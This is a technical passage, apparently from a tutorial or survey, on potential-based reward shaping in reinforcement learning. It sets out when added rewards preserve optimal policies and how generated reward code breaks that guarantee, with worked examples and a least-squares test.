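This is Bellman's equation for the shaped reward, so the new action values are the old ones minus Φ(s). The value of every action available in s changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps and credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

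Potential-based shaping also preserves how far any policy falls short of the best return, so a policy that is 0.05 short under the shaped reward is 0.05 short under the task reward too. These gaps matter because training rarely finds an exact optimum. With the bonus of 0.2 at γ = 0.9, finishing is still optimal, but looping forever is only 0.05 worse, compared with 1 worse without the bonus. An agent could come very close to the best possible return without ever finishing. With the potential-based term instead, the gap stays at 1.

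Potential-based shaping would also preserve a mistake in the task reward, such as a reward of 1 for finishing when the designer wanted the agent to wait in A.

### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also showed a converse in 1999, which people often overstate. Without further assumptions about the task, the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy are adding a potential-based reward and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. For any other form of F, there is some environment and task reward in which adding F makes a suboptimal policy look best, but this need not happen in every environment.

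The bonus of 0.2 isn't potential-based. If it were, Φ(B) would have to be 0 because finishing from B earns no bonus, and Φ(A) would have to be 0 because stepping from B back to A earns none either. Entering B from A would then earn no bonus, but it earns 0.2. At γ = 0.9, the bonus still leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the reward for finishing is 1. If that reward is 0.9 instead, looping becomes the best policy, since it earns 0.95. If there is no reward for finishing, every policy is equally good under the task reward, and any positive bonus makes looping strictly better than the rest.

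The original proof of the converse assumes the designer knows so little about the environment that any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more, for example that a robot can't teleport across the room. Jenner and colleagues show that this kind of knowledge often doesn't make other forms of shaping safe. Their result requires only that, whenever a state could lead to two different next states, there could be separate actions leading to each. For example, if the designer of a grid world knows that agents move one cell at a time but not where the walls are, potential-based terms are still the only added rewards that are safe in every case.

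For a generated reward, then, finding a term that isn't potential-based removes the guarantee, but doesn't show that the optimal policy has changed.

### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why shaping terms help Q-learning even though they always add up to the same constant. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step with reward r, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The table needs initial values, which are often zeros.

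Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts with a table of zeros and trains with the potential-based term. The other trains on the task reward alone, but its table starts with Φ(s) for every action in state s. In the two-cell example, suppose both learners step from A into B. The shaped learner receives 0.27 and its estimate for B is 0, so its estimate for A is too low by 0.27. The other learner receives nothing, but its estimate for B is 0.3, so its estimate for A is too low by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. When both then finish, the shaped learner receives 0.7 where its estimate was 0, and the other receives 1 where its estimate was 0.3, so both errors are 0.7. Wiewiora proves by induction that if both learners have the same experiences, their corrections match at every step, so their tables always differ by Φ(s).

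Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the action values in a state. Examples include always taking the highest-valued action, or taking it except for an occasional random move. Under these rules the two learners also behave identically. The potential therefore works as a first guess at how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. This helps explain why it can't change the optimal policy.

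*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict because both learners must see the same sequence of samples. This criticism seems too harsh for learners that store their values in a table. If two such learners choose each action with the same probabilities, their experiences will have the same distribution, even if particular runs differ. The equivalence is less certain with neural networks, because correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, and a designer can't just write Φ into the starting values. It also fails for action rules that depend on the absolute size of the values. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful in continuous environments, because a designer can use any function of the state as a potential, even one that the learner's representation can't express.

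The equivalence also implies that a potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the starting values are too low, the number of steps needed to find it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial growth. A potential shifts the starting values, so a bad one can cause the same delay. The optimal policy would be unchanged, but the agent might take a very long time to learn it.

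An obvious choice of potential is V\*, the true value of each state. Every state then has an optimal value of zero under the shaped reward. In a deterministic task, optimal actions earn exactly 0 and all others earn less, so the agent can identify an optimal action by looking one step ahead. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this potential in a 25 × 25 grid world and found that learning speed still depended heavily on the agent's initial value estimates. If these start at zero, trying an optimal action leaves its estimate at zero, the same as for actions the agent hasn't tried. If they start slightly below zero, the optimal action's estimate rises above those of untried actions as soon as the agent tries it.

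Designers don't know V\* in advance, so they approximate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this in a grid where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. Each step gives a reward of −1. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to account for the random moves. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Both kinds of potential substantially reduced learning time.

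### Other changes that leave the optimal policies alone

Potential-based terms are not the only safe changes once the designer knows something about the environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue which changes to a reward preserve which of its consequences. Four of them bear on optimal policies:

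| Change | Requirement | Safe if the transition probabilities change? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Multiply the entire reward by the same positive number | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping | Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Yes |
| Redistribution over next states | Keep the expected reward for each state and action the same | No |
| General optimality-preserving change | Keep the same actions optimal in every state | Not in general |

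Positive scaling is sure to preserve the optimal policy only if it applies to the whole reward. Doubling the weight of one term in a generated sum, as later rounds of a reward search tend to do, can easily change the optimal policy. The exception is a potential-based term, which a designer can give any weight, even a negative one, without changing the optimal policy, because any multiple of a potential is also a potential.

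A transformation that keeps rewards in the same order can also change the optimal policy. Suppose one plan earns a single reward of 9 and another earns 4 twice, without discounting. The first plan is better, with a total of 9 rather than 8. Taking the square root of every reward makes the second plan better, with a total of 4 rather than 3. Squashing a task reward into a convenient range can have the same effect.

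Redistribution relies on an action having several possible outcomes. For example, the floor in cell A might be slippery, so that half of the agent's attempts to enter B fail and leave it in A. A designer could add 0.5 for a success and subtract 0.5 for a failure. The expected reward for trying is still zero, so the action values don't change. But if the agent later trains on a better floor, where only one attempt in five fails, each attempt earns 0.3 on average. With γ = 0.9, looping from B is then worth 1.57, and finishing is no longer optimal.

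Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any expected rewards you choose, some redistribution that was harmless under the old transition probabilities produces them under the new ones, wherever the two differ. Their example is a robot moved from a simulator to the real world. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this problem, because the proof that it preserves the optimal policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

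The last row of the table covers every reward with the same optimal policies as the task reward in one particular environment. A reward R₂ belongs to this class if there is a function Ψ, a number for each state, such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under the task reward. Ψ is the value function for R₂. The condition keeps the right actions tied for best and everything else strictly worse.

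The bonus of 0.2 passes this test at γ = 0.9. Let Ψ(B) = 1 and Ψ(A) = 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Finishing from B gives 1, while stepping back gives slightly less, 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, Ψ(A) rises to 1.19 and stepping back gives 1.18, so the bonus fails the test. The class is much larger than the potential-based one, but using it requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would hardly need a dense reward. Researchers have also found broader safe forms that need less knowledge, usually by correcting an existing reward.

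Skalse and colleagues note that ordinary algorithms may not find a global optimum, so it can be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies and not only which ones are optimal. Some algorithms also deliberately train towards a partly random policy by rewarding randomness. The only reward changes guaranteed to preserve such a policy are potential-based shaping, redistribution and combinations of the two. Scaling does not preserve it, because doubling the reward makes the bonus for randomness relatively smaller and the resulting policy less random.

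### The usual parts of a generated reward

This table compares the familiar parts of a generated reward with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The distance to a target is d before the step and d′ after it. The weights w and b are positive, the task reward is also present, and any potential is zero at the end of an episode.

| Term | Typical form | Safe in every environment? | How it can change the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
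| Distance penalty | −w·d′ | No | The agent avoids a necessary detour |
| Repeatable bonus | b each time an event occurs | No | The agent repeats the event forever |
| One-time bonus | b the first time only | No, but the gain is at most b | The agent makes a detour to collect it |
| Action cost | −w × (sum of squared commands) | No | The agent moves more slowly or not at all |
| Progress difference | w(d − d′) | Only without discounting | The agent prefers to stay somewhat closer |
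| Discounted progress difference | w(d − γd′) | Yes | It can't |

A distance penalty misuses a sensible potential by penalizing the agent for where it is instead of for how its position changes. Suppose a robot's gripper starts at the handle of a locked door, and the key is five steps away. The robot needs ten steps to fetch the key and return, and then earns 1 for unlocking the door. With γ = 0.99, the trip is worth 0.90 under the task reward. A penalty of 0.1 per step for each unit of distance from the handle subtracts 2.40, leaving −1.50, so the robot does better to stay at the handle and earn nothing. If the designer instead uses minus 0.1 times the distance as a potential, the shaping terms for the whole trip add up to zero and fetching the key is worth 0.90 again. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, warn that naively formulated rewards can conflict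 with the desired behavior in this way, or lead to erratic performance if the designer doesn't tune them well.

A positive reward for closeness, such as exp(−10d), is usually worse. At γ = 0.99, staying near the handle forever earns a discounted return of almost 100, compared with 1 for opening the door.

The bonus in the two-cell example is repeatable, and so is the 0.02 that one of Haiku's functions gave for every forward step. One way to make a grasping bonus safe is to give "holding the handle" a potential of 0.5. At γ = 0.99, grasping then adds 0.495 to the reward, letting go subtracts 0.5, and each step spent holding subtracts 0.005. Generated code often includes the reward for grasping but omits the penalty for letting go.

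Storing a record so that the agent gets the bonus only once prevents endless looping, but doesn't make the term potential-based. If an agent starts in B with γ = 0.99 and a one-time bonus of 0.2, its best plan is to step back, collect the bonus on the way in and then finish, for a total of 1.18. It completes the task two steps late. The loss in task return is limited, because a single bonus can't make up for losing more than b. If the agent starts in A, it collects the bonus on the only route to the finish, so the optimal policy doesn't change. One-time bonuses are therefore fairly safe when they are small and mark something every good policy has to do anyway. A large bonus for an optional milestone is riskier. The record also has to be part of the state, because otherwise the same move from A to B earns different rewards at different times and the agent can't observe why.

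An action penalty can't be potential-based if two actions with different penalties lead to the same next state, because F depends only on the states. For example, if an arm with seven joints has a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squared commands, a full command of 1 on every joint gives a penalty of 0.07 per step. If reaching and opening the door takes 20 steps at full speed, the discounted penalty is 1.27 and the discounted reward is 0.83, for a net loss of 0.45. If speed is proportional to the command, moving more slowly greatly reduces the total penalty, and the best constant-speed plan takes about 75 steps. If the door needs full force throughout, the arm should stay still.

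A designer who wants gentle movement may prefer the 75-step plan. The penalty is then part of the objective and belongs in the task reward, so it doesn't matter whether adding it preserves the optimum of a task reward without it. The theorem can't determine which terms belong in the task reward.

The progress difference comes closest to being safe. Parr remarks that people sometimes skip the discount in practice, and a little algebra shows what the omission does:

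w(d − d′) = w(d − γd′) − w(1 − γ)d′.

The first part on the right-hand side is exactly potential-based. The rest is a distance penalty with its weight multiplied by 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at the usual discount factor. For the robot that has to fetch a key, the loss falls from 2.40 to 0.02, and fetching the key is still clearly best. The total over an episode never exceeds w times the starting distance. But the remaining penalty can change which of two policies ranks higher when they are nearly equal under the task reward, and it grows if the agent has to spend a long time far from the target.

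That limit disappears if a change of a few characters in the code makes the reward max(0, d − d′), which no longer penalizes moving away. The agent can then collect reward for the same progress again and again, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did.

A weighted sum of potential-based terms is also potential-based, and its potential is the weighted sum of their potentials. Adding even one term that isn't potential-based removes the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Clipping the total reward can also remove it, because the shaping terms may then no longer cancel.

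All of this assumes the agent still receives the task reward. If a system replaces the task reward with a sum of only potential-based terms, every policy earns −Φ(s₀), and the agent has no reason to prefer opening the door to ignoring it. A replacement reward therefore needs at least one term that isn't potential-based to specify the task.

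## Conditions under which the guarantee fails

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy because the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and pays it back on leaving. Code can contain something that looks like γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and still get this balance wrong. Let aₜ be the number that the code uses for the potential of the agent's state at step t when the agent arrives there, and let dₜ be the number it subtracts when the agent leaves. The discounted shaping terms then add up to

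−d₀ + γ(a₁ − d₁) + γ²(a₂ − d₂) + γ³(a₃ − d₃) + …

If the two numbers match at every step, only −d₀ remains. A mismatch leaves an extra term that acts like any other bonus or penalty. The optimal policy can change if the agent's actions affect the size of that term.

### Episodes that end

An agent enters the last state of an episode but never leaves it, so the shaping reward adds that state's potential without later subtracting it. After n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the total. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) points out that the agent's actions help determine both n and the final state sₙ.

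In his example, an agent chooses between two ways of ending an episode. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10, which is true of practically every discount factor in use.

The remedy is to set the terminal state's potential to zero, as the proof requires, so that the last step cancels whatever potential the agent had built up. Setting the last shaping reward itself to zero, for example with a line of code that skips shaping when the episode is over, doesn't work. Grześ proposed this in an earlier thesis and later showed that it only moves the leftover potential to the state before the end.

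In the two-cell example, the agent in B can finish for a reward of 1 or step back to A, and γ is 0.9. Let the potential be minus twice the number of steps to the finish, a sensible guess at how promising each cell is, so Φ(B) = −2 and Φ(A) = −4. If the code skips shaping on the last step, finishing at once earns 1 and moving back and forth forever earns 2, so looping is better. If the code instead shapes the last step with a terminal potential of zero, finishing at once earns 1 + 2 = 3 and beats looping by 1, as it does under the task reward.

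This mistake is easy to miss in a numerical check. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as potentials and prove that the optimal policy stays the same, assuming the task never ends. They test the result in a small environment where episodes end. From state 0, the agent moves forward to state 1 and then to state 2, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. A "stay" action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to state 0. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy has a value of 0.9 from state 0.

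One of their tests sets the potential to 1 everywhere. According to the theorem, the shaped value should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, but Hounwanou and colleagues report 0.71. Their figure is what one gets by leaving the terminal potential at 1:

−0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.71.

The difference of 0.81 is γ² × 1, the discounted terminal potential, which no later shaping reward subtracts. The description of this term as vanishing is correct only if the task never ends.

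Moving forward remained the best policy under all four tested potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward. But with a terminal potential of −20 and zero elsewhere, the optimal agent never finishes. Finishing is worth 0.9 × (1 − 18) = −15.3, while moving back and forth between states 0 and 1 loses 0.1 on every second step and is worth about −0.47. A terminal potential of −1.7 is enough to cause this. The method multiplies scores between 0 and 1 by a positive constant, so it wouldn't produce a negative potential. Its risk is that a bad ending has a high score, as in Grześ's example.

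Setting the potential to zero at terminal states can give an agent a positive reward for ending an episode in failure. *Reward Machines* (2020) illustrates this with an agent that fetches coffee and should avoid breaking decorations. Breaking one ends the episode. Because the potentials elsewhere are negative, with γ = 0.9 the agent receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee. Doing nothing earns 0.09 per step, for a discounted total that is also 0.9, so the two are equally good under the shaped reward. They are also equally good under the task reward, where both earn nothing. Shaping preserves this tie, so a designer who considers breakage worse than inaction has to add a penalty to the task reward.

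*Reward Machines* attributes the problem to terminal states with different potentials. With discounting, the potential of every terminal state must be zero, because a shared nonzero value C leaves a term γⁿC that depends on the episode's length. A positive C favors finishing early, and a negative C favors delay. Grześ shows that any shared constant is safe in undiscounted tasks that always terminate.

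If training stops every episode after a time limit, such as 1,000 steps, the agent may be in any state when the episode ends. Grześ treats that state as terminal for that episode, so its potential must be zero, but the same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the potential then depends on time as well as on the state.

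This rule applies only if the learner assigns the last state a value of zero. Many implementations instead treat a time limit as an interruption and add the learner's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. That estimate is learned from shaped rewards, so if it is accurate, it is already lower by Φ(sₙ), which cancels the final potential. Setting the potential to zero would then create the error it was meant to prevent. A reviewer therefore needs to see both the reward function and how the training code handles time limits.

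Some designers deliberately keep nonzero terminal potentials. If the only task reward is for reaching a goal, zero terminal potentials give every failed episode the same total, −Φ(s₀), however close the agent came. An algorithm that learns only by comparing the totals of whole episodes would get no help from the shaping until it first succeeded. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero terminal potentials for this reason, giving up the guarantee of an identical policy for potentially faster learning. That may be worthwhile, but the added reward then needs the same scrutiny as any other bonus.

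### Subgoals that change during an episode

In Hounwanou and colleagues' method, a language model divides the task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and then opening a door, and scores how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential Φ(s, g) therefore depends on both the state s and the subgoal g. Their shaping term is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g),

with the same subgoal in both places. Suppose a step completes g and the next subgoal, g′, takes over. The agent has just gained the potential of s′ as measured for g, but on its next step it pays back the potential of s′ as measured for g′. Each switch therefore leaves Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′) in the total, before discounting. This will usually be positive, because the agent has just completed one subgoal and barely started the next.

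For example, suppose an agent can finish a task in one step by taking a shortcut, or in two steps by going through a waypoint. Finishing earns 1 and γ is 0.9, so under the task reward the shortcut is worth 1 and the longer route 0.9. The first subgoal is to reach the waypoint. The agent's score for this subgoal is 0 at the start and 1 at the waypoint, and its score for the next subgoal is 0 at the waypoint. The terminal potential is zero.

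| Route | Task reward only | Old subgoal at the next state | New subgoal at the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Through the waypoint | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

With the printed formula, reaching the waypoint earns an extra 0.9 that the agent never pays back, and the longer route becomes the best one. The proof treats each pair of state and subgoal as a single state. This is a sound approach, but it requires the new pair in the first term:

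F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

The pseudocode has the same mismatch as the formula. It didn't affect the paper's training results because Hounwanou and colleagues left shaping off in those runs to save computation.

Replanning can leave the agent with unearned reward even when it completes no subgoal. The system asks for a new plan at regular intervals and when the agent takes too long over a subgoal. An agent at a locked door might have a score of 0.8 for "open the door". If the new plan begins with "find the key", for which its score is 0.1, the formula as printed leaves it with an unearned 0.7 before discounting. An agent that learns to trigger such changes could collect unearned reward repeatedly.

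The corrected formula doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can give the agent a large penalty for making progress. If the agent's score was 0.8 just before it completed a subgoal, and its score for the next subgoal is 0, completing the subgoal gives a shaping reward of −0.8. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score avoids this, so the same step earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.1.

### A missing or mismatched discount factor

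Programmers often leave out γ and write the shaping term as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as in the progress difference. With discounting, the agent then gains slightly too much on each arrival, and the shaping terms add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

Leaving out γ therefore adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at every step. For the progress difference, this term was a small distance penalty. When the potential is positive, as with a progress score between 0 and 1, the term is a small reward for every step the agent spends in a promising state.

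Suppose an agent is next to the goal, in a state with a potential of 1.5. Finishing earns a task reward of 1, and the terminal potential is zero. If the shaping formula omits γ, finishing gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and waiting gives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 at every step, so the optimal agent waits forever. With the correct formula and γ = 0.9, finishing still gives −0.5, but waiting gives −0.15 per step, a discounted total of −1.5, so finishing is better by 1.

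A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't solve the problem. At γ = 0.99, the bonus is only 0.015 per step, but the agent gives weight to bonuses much further into the future, so waiting is still worth 0 and finishing −0.5. At any discount factor, waiting beside the goal is better than finishing if the potential there exceeds the reward for finishing.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep their potential below 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal earns 1. They do this to help learning, but the cap would also keep the agent from preferring to wait beside the goal if someone left γ out of the shaping reward. It wouldn't preserve the ranking of every pair of routes, since the one through higher-potential states would still gain an advantage.

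The shaping term must also use the same γ as the learner, as Devlin and Kudenko state in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). The reward function and the training settings are often in different files, so it is easy to change one γ and not the other. If the shaping code uses 0.99 and the learner uses 0.9, waiting in the example above gives −0.015 per step, for a discounted total of −0.15, while finishing still gives −0.5. The agent then does better to wait, even though the shaping term has the standard form.

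### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential. Automated systems often revise theirs as the agent explores, and researchers once thought that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it doesn't. Their shaping term is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The agent pays back exactly the number it gained on arrival, even if the potential of that state has changed in the meantime. The terms cancel as before, and the total is −Φ(s₀, t₀). The terminal potential still has to be zero.

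They tested this with potentials that never stopped changing. An agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to increase with distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from it. Over 100 repetitions, agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes, but they took longer than agents without shaping.

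In tasks with several learning agents, the theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. These are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach, and therefore the team's final behavior. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents could settle for a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate for 10, with a penalty of 10 if they failed. The agents learned to coordinate in fewer than 10% of cases without shaping, and more often with random shaping because it changed how they explored. Grześ adds that assigning a large potential to the terminal state for failed coordination would make failure a new equilibrium.

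Devlin and Kudenko's formula is easy to get wrong in code. A programmer might call the potential function on both states after each step, when the potential may already have changed since the agent arrived in s. It is safer to calculate the potential once on arrival, store it, and subtract the stored value on the next step. This also helps when a language model gives varying scores for the same state. If the code scores the state twice and the scores vary randomly around the same average, the errors cancel on average and only make learning noisier, but they may not cancel if the model has changed between the two calls.

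Scheduled weights cause a similar problem. Designers often want strong shaping at first and less later, so they multiply the shaping term by a weight w that falls over time. If the weight falls during an episode, the agent is rewarded at the old weight when it gains potential but penalized at the lower weight when it later loses that potential.

Suppose an agent can finish at once for a reward of 1, or go through a side room with a potential of 2 and then finish. The starting potential is 0, γ is 0.9, and the weight drops from 1 to 0 after the first step. Entering the side room earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, leaving it costs nothing, and finishing one step later adds 0.9. The detour is worth 2.7 instead of 0.9. To prevent this, the designer can treat the weight as part of the potential and use

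F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s),

where w′ is the weight in force from the agent's arrival in s′. A simpler solution is to change the weight only between episodes. Each episode then has one fixed potential, and its terms cancel.

### Stored experience

Many learning algorithms save the agent's past steps, with their rewards, in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the potential has changed since a step was saved, the designer has to decide whether to keep the old shaping reward or recalculate it.

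Suppose an agent waited for one step in a state whose potential was 0.2 at the time, and retraining has since raised it to 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the three ways to treat this saved step have very different effects:

| Treatment of the saved step | Shaping reward | Value of waiting forever at that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original reward | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| Recalculate both potentials | −0.08 | −0.8 |
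| Recalculate only the potential on arrival | 0.52 | 5.2 |

In the last row, the agent receives the new potential minus the old one. If success gives a reward of 1, a learner that trains on this saved step will value waiting far more than finishing.

Müller and Kudenko's system, VLM-PBRS, learns its potential from a vision-language model's comparisons of images. After each update, it recalculates the shaping rewards in the replay buffer. They cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to argue that this preserves the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma objects that the theorem doesn't cover this procedure. If the system recalculates only the potential of the state the agent enters, the terms no longer cancel. If it also recalculates the potential of the state the agent leaves, each version of the buffer has a valid shaping reward with a fixed potential, but the learner faces a series of different problems,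 whereas the theorem covers a single changing one. Bahrpeyma finds the published description unclear about which the system does, and treats the guarantee as unverified.

The objection to the citation is correct, but the system's optimum is probably preserved. The pseudocode recalculates the shaping rewards with the updated model, and the paper's formula uses one potential for both states, so both potentials appear to change together. The 1999 theorem then applies separately to every version of the buffer. Each version has the same optimal policies as the task reward, so a policy that is optimal for the last version is optimal for the task. Neither theorem shows that a learner will find that policy while the rewards keep changing. After an update, the learner's old value estimates are wrong by different amounts in different states, and it needs time to correct them.

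Keeping the original rewards is closer to Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, but it can also mislead a learner. Suppose two actions in a state both finish the task for a reward of 1. The agent tried one when the state's potential was 0.2 and the other when it was 0.8. The saved rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first action looks much better, although the two are equally good. More experience with both actions would correct this if the potential settled. Recalculating both rewards from the state's current potential removes the discrepancy immediately.

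Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at fixed intervals and emptying the replay buffer each time, which avoids mixing versions of the potential but discards experience. Algorithms that estimate values from several consecutive steps also need to avoid combining steps with different potentials in one estimate. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which approach works best. Algorithms that train only on fresh experience don't have the replay problem, but they still have to adjust when the potential changes.

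### Clipping and normalization

Training code often clips every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, to keep learning stable. This can break the guarantee for potential-based terms that exceed the range, because clipping may remove more from the reward for entering a state than from the penalty for leaving it, or the reverse.

In the two-cell example, let Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(A) = 0, with γ = 0.9. These are the rewards for each move:

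| Move | Shaped reward | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2.7 | 1 |
| B to A | −3 | −1 |
| B to finish | 1 − 3 = −2 | −1 |

Before clipping, finishing at once from B is worth −2 and looping forever is worth −3. After clipping, finishing is worth −1 and looping forever is worth about −0.53, so the optimal agent never finishes. If the potential in B were 0.3, every reward would stay within the range and clipping would have no effect. A designer can clip the potential instead of the reward, since the theorem applies to any bounded potential.

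Normalization rescales rewards during training, usually with a running average and standard deviation. Dividing the whole reward by a positive constant preserves the optimal policy. But if the divisor changes during an episode, then, as with a scheduled weight, the shaping reward adds a potential at one scale and subtracts it at another, so the two don't fully cancel. The effect is usually small because the divisor changes slowly.

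Subtracting the average reward is riskier in tasks that can end. If the average has been −0.05, subtracting it adds 0.05 to the reward at every step. At γ = 0.99, an agent that never finishes can collect an extra 5 in discounted reward, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing. The bonus shrinks as the running average changes, but by then the agent may have learned to delay.

Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and the shaping term separately. A large potential increases the standard deviation of the combined reward, so normalization shrinks the task reward as well. If a shaping term raises the standard deviation from 1 to 10, a success that earned 1 now earns 0.1. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the learner has a much weaker signal for telling them apart, and any separate bonus for random behavior becomes ten times as large relative to the task reward.

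### Finite training and neural networks

A potential can satisfy every condition above and still affect the policy that training produces. Adding the same constant c to all nonterminal potentials can do this, even though in theory it makes no difference. It lowers the reward by (1 − γ)c on every ordinary step and by c on the final step. For any policy, these losses add up to exactly c after discounting.

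*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that shifts in the potential function matter when neural networks estimate the values. Bahrpeyma cites the paper as evidence that a guarantee about the optimal policy doesn't describe how an agent learns.

A calculation shows how a shift can help. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot moves slightly closer to its target, raising the potential from 0.900 to 0.905. The shaping reward is

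0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900 = −0.004,

a small penalty for moving in the right direction. Staying still would cost 0.009, so moving closer is still the better choice, but a learner has to try both to find this out. If its value estimates start at zero, untried actions will look better than the one that made progress. After a shift of −0.9, the same movement raises the potential from 0 to 0.005 and earns about 0.005. Staying still now earns 0, and moving the same distance away loses about 0.005. The learner can see from the sign of a single reward whether it moved closer. Small movements are common in robot control, where each step lasts a fraction of a second.

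Shifting all potentials by a constant can also do harm. Lowering them by 1 adds 0.01 to the reward for every ordinary step, so an agent that starts with value estimates of zero may repeat whatever it tried first because that action looks better than the alternatives. Raising them by 1 makes familiar actions look worse than untried ones, which encourages exploration. Both effects follow from Wiewiora's result that a potential acts as a set of starting values. In tasks with an end, a shift also changes the immediate reward for finishing, because the terminal potential has to stay at zero. Bahrpeyma argues that this changes the incentive to finish, but the total advantage of finishing over continuing stays the same because the shift changes every policy's return by the same amount. A shift might therefore affect an agent with poor value estimates, but not one with accurate estimates.

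The size of the potential matters for the same reason. Müller and Kudenko cap it at 0.9, so an agent receives a reward of at least 0.1 the first time it reaches the goal. If the potential beside the goal were 1.5, that first success would give a reward of −0.5. The theorem doesn't require the cap, because the agent would receive even less total reward by staying away, but a learner that hasn't yet discovered this may start avoiding the goal.

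Neural networks add another source of error because they may treat two different states as the same. Suppose a network can't distinguish state X, with a potential of 1, from state Y, with a potential of 0. In both states, turning left or right finishes the task for a reward of 1. If the agent has mostly turned left in X and right in Y, its average shaped reward will be close to 0 for turning left and close to 1 for turning right. The shaping terms still cancel over each whole episode, so the best policy the network can represent hasn't changed, but the learner's estimates favor turning right even though neither action is better.

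Bahrpeyma also cites 2023 work by Gupta and colleagues that found settings where potential-based shaping substantially reduced performance. If training stops before the agent has corrected a misleading potential, its policy can earn less task reward than one trained without shaping.

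## Testing whether a generated reward changes the optimal policy

The most exact test checks whether the added reward has the potential-based form. It can be done without an agent, using the reward code, the discount factor and a list of the transitions an agent can make. An agent's failure is weak evidence against the reward it trained on, because learning can fail for many other reasons.

### Solving for the potential

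Subtract the task reward from the generated reward to get the added term F. Every possible transition then gives one linear equation,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′),

in which the potentials are the unknowns and every terminal state has a potential of zero. If some Φ satisfies all the equations, F is safe. If none does, the method of least squares finds the Φ with the smallest sum of squared errors. The errors that remain, called residuals, are the part of F that no potential can explain.

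For the two-cell loop with a bonus of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the equations are:

- A to B: 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.2
- B to A: 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(B) = 0
- B to finish: 0 − Φ(B) = 0

The first two have a solution, Φ(A) = −1.05 and Φ(B) = −0.95. A reviewer who looked only at the cycle would therefore conclude that the bonus is potential-based, although the agent collects it on every lap. The contradiction appears at the exit. With these potentials, finishing would have to earn an extra 0.95, and the code adds nothing there. Least squares spreads the error over all three moves:

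| Move | Added reward | Closest potential-based term | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| B to A | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| B to finish | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

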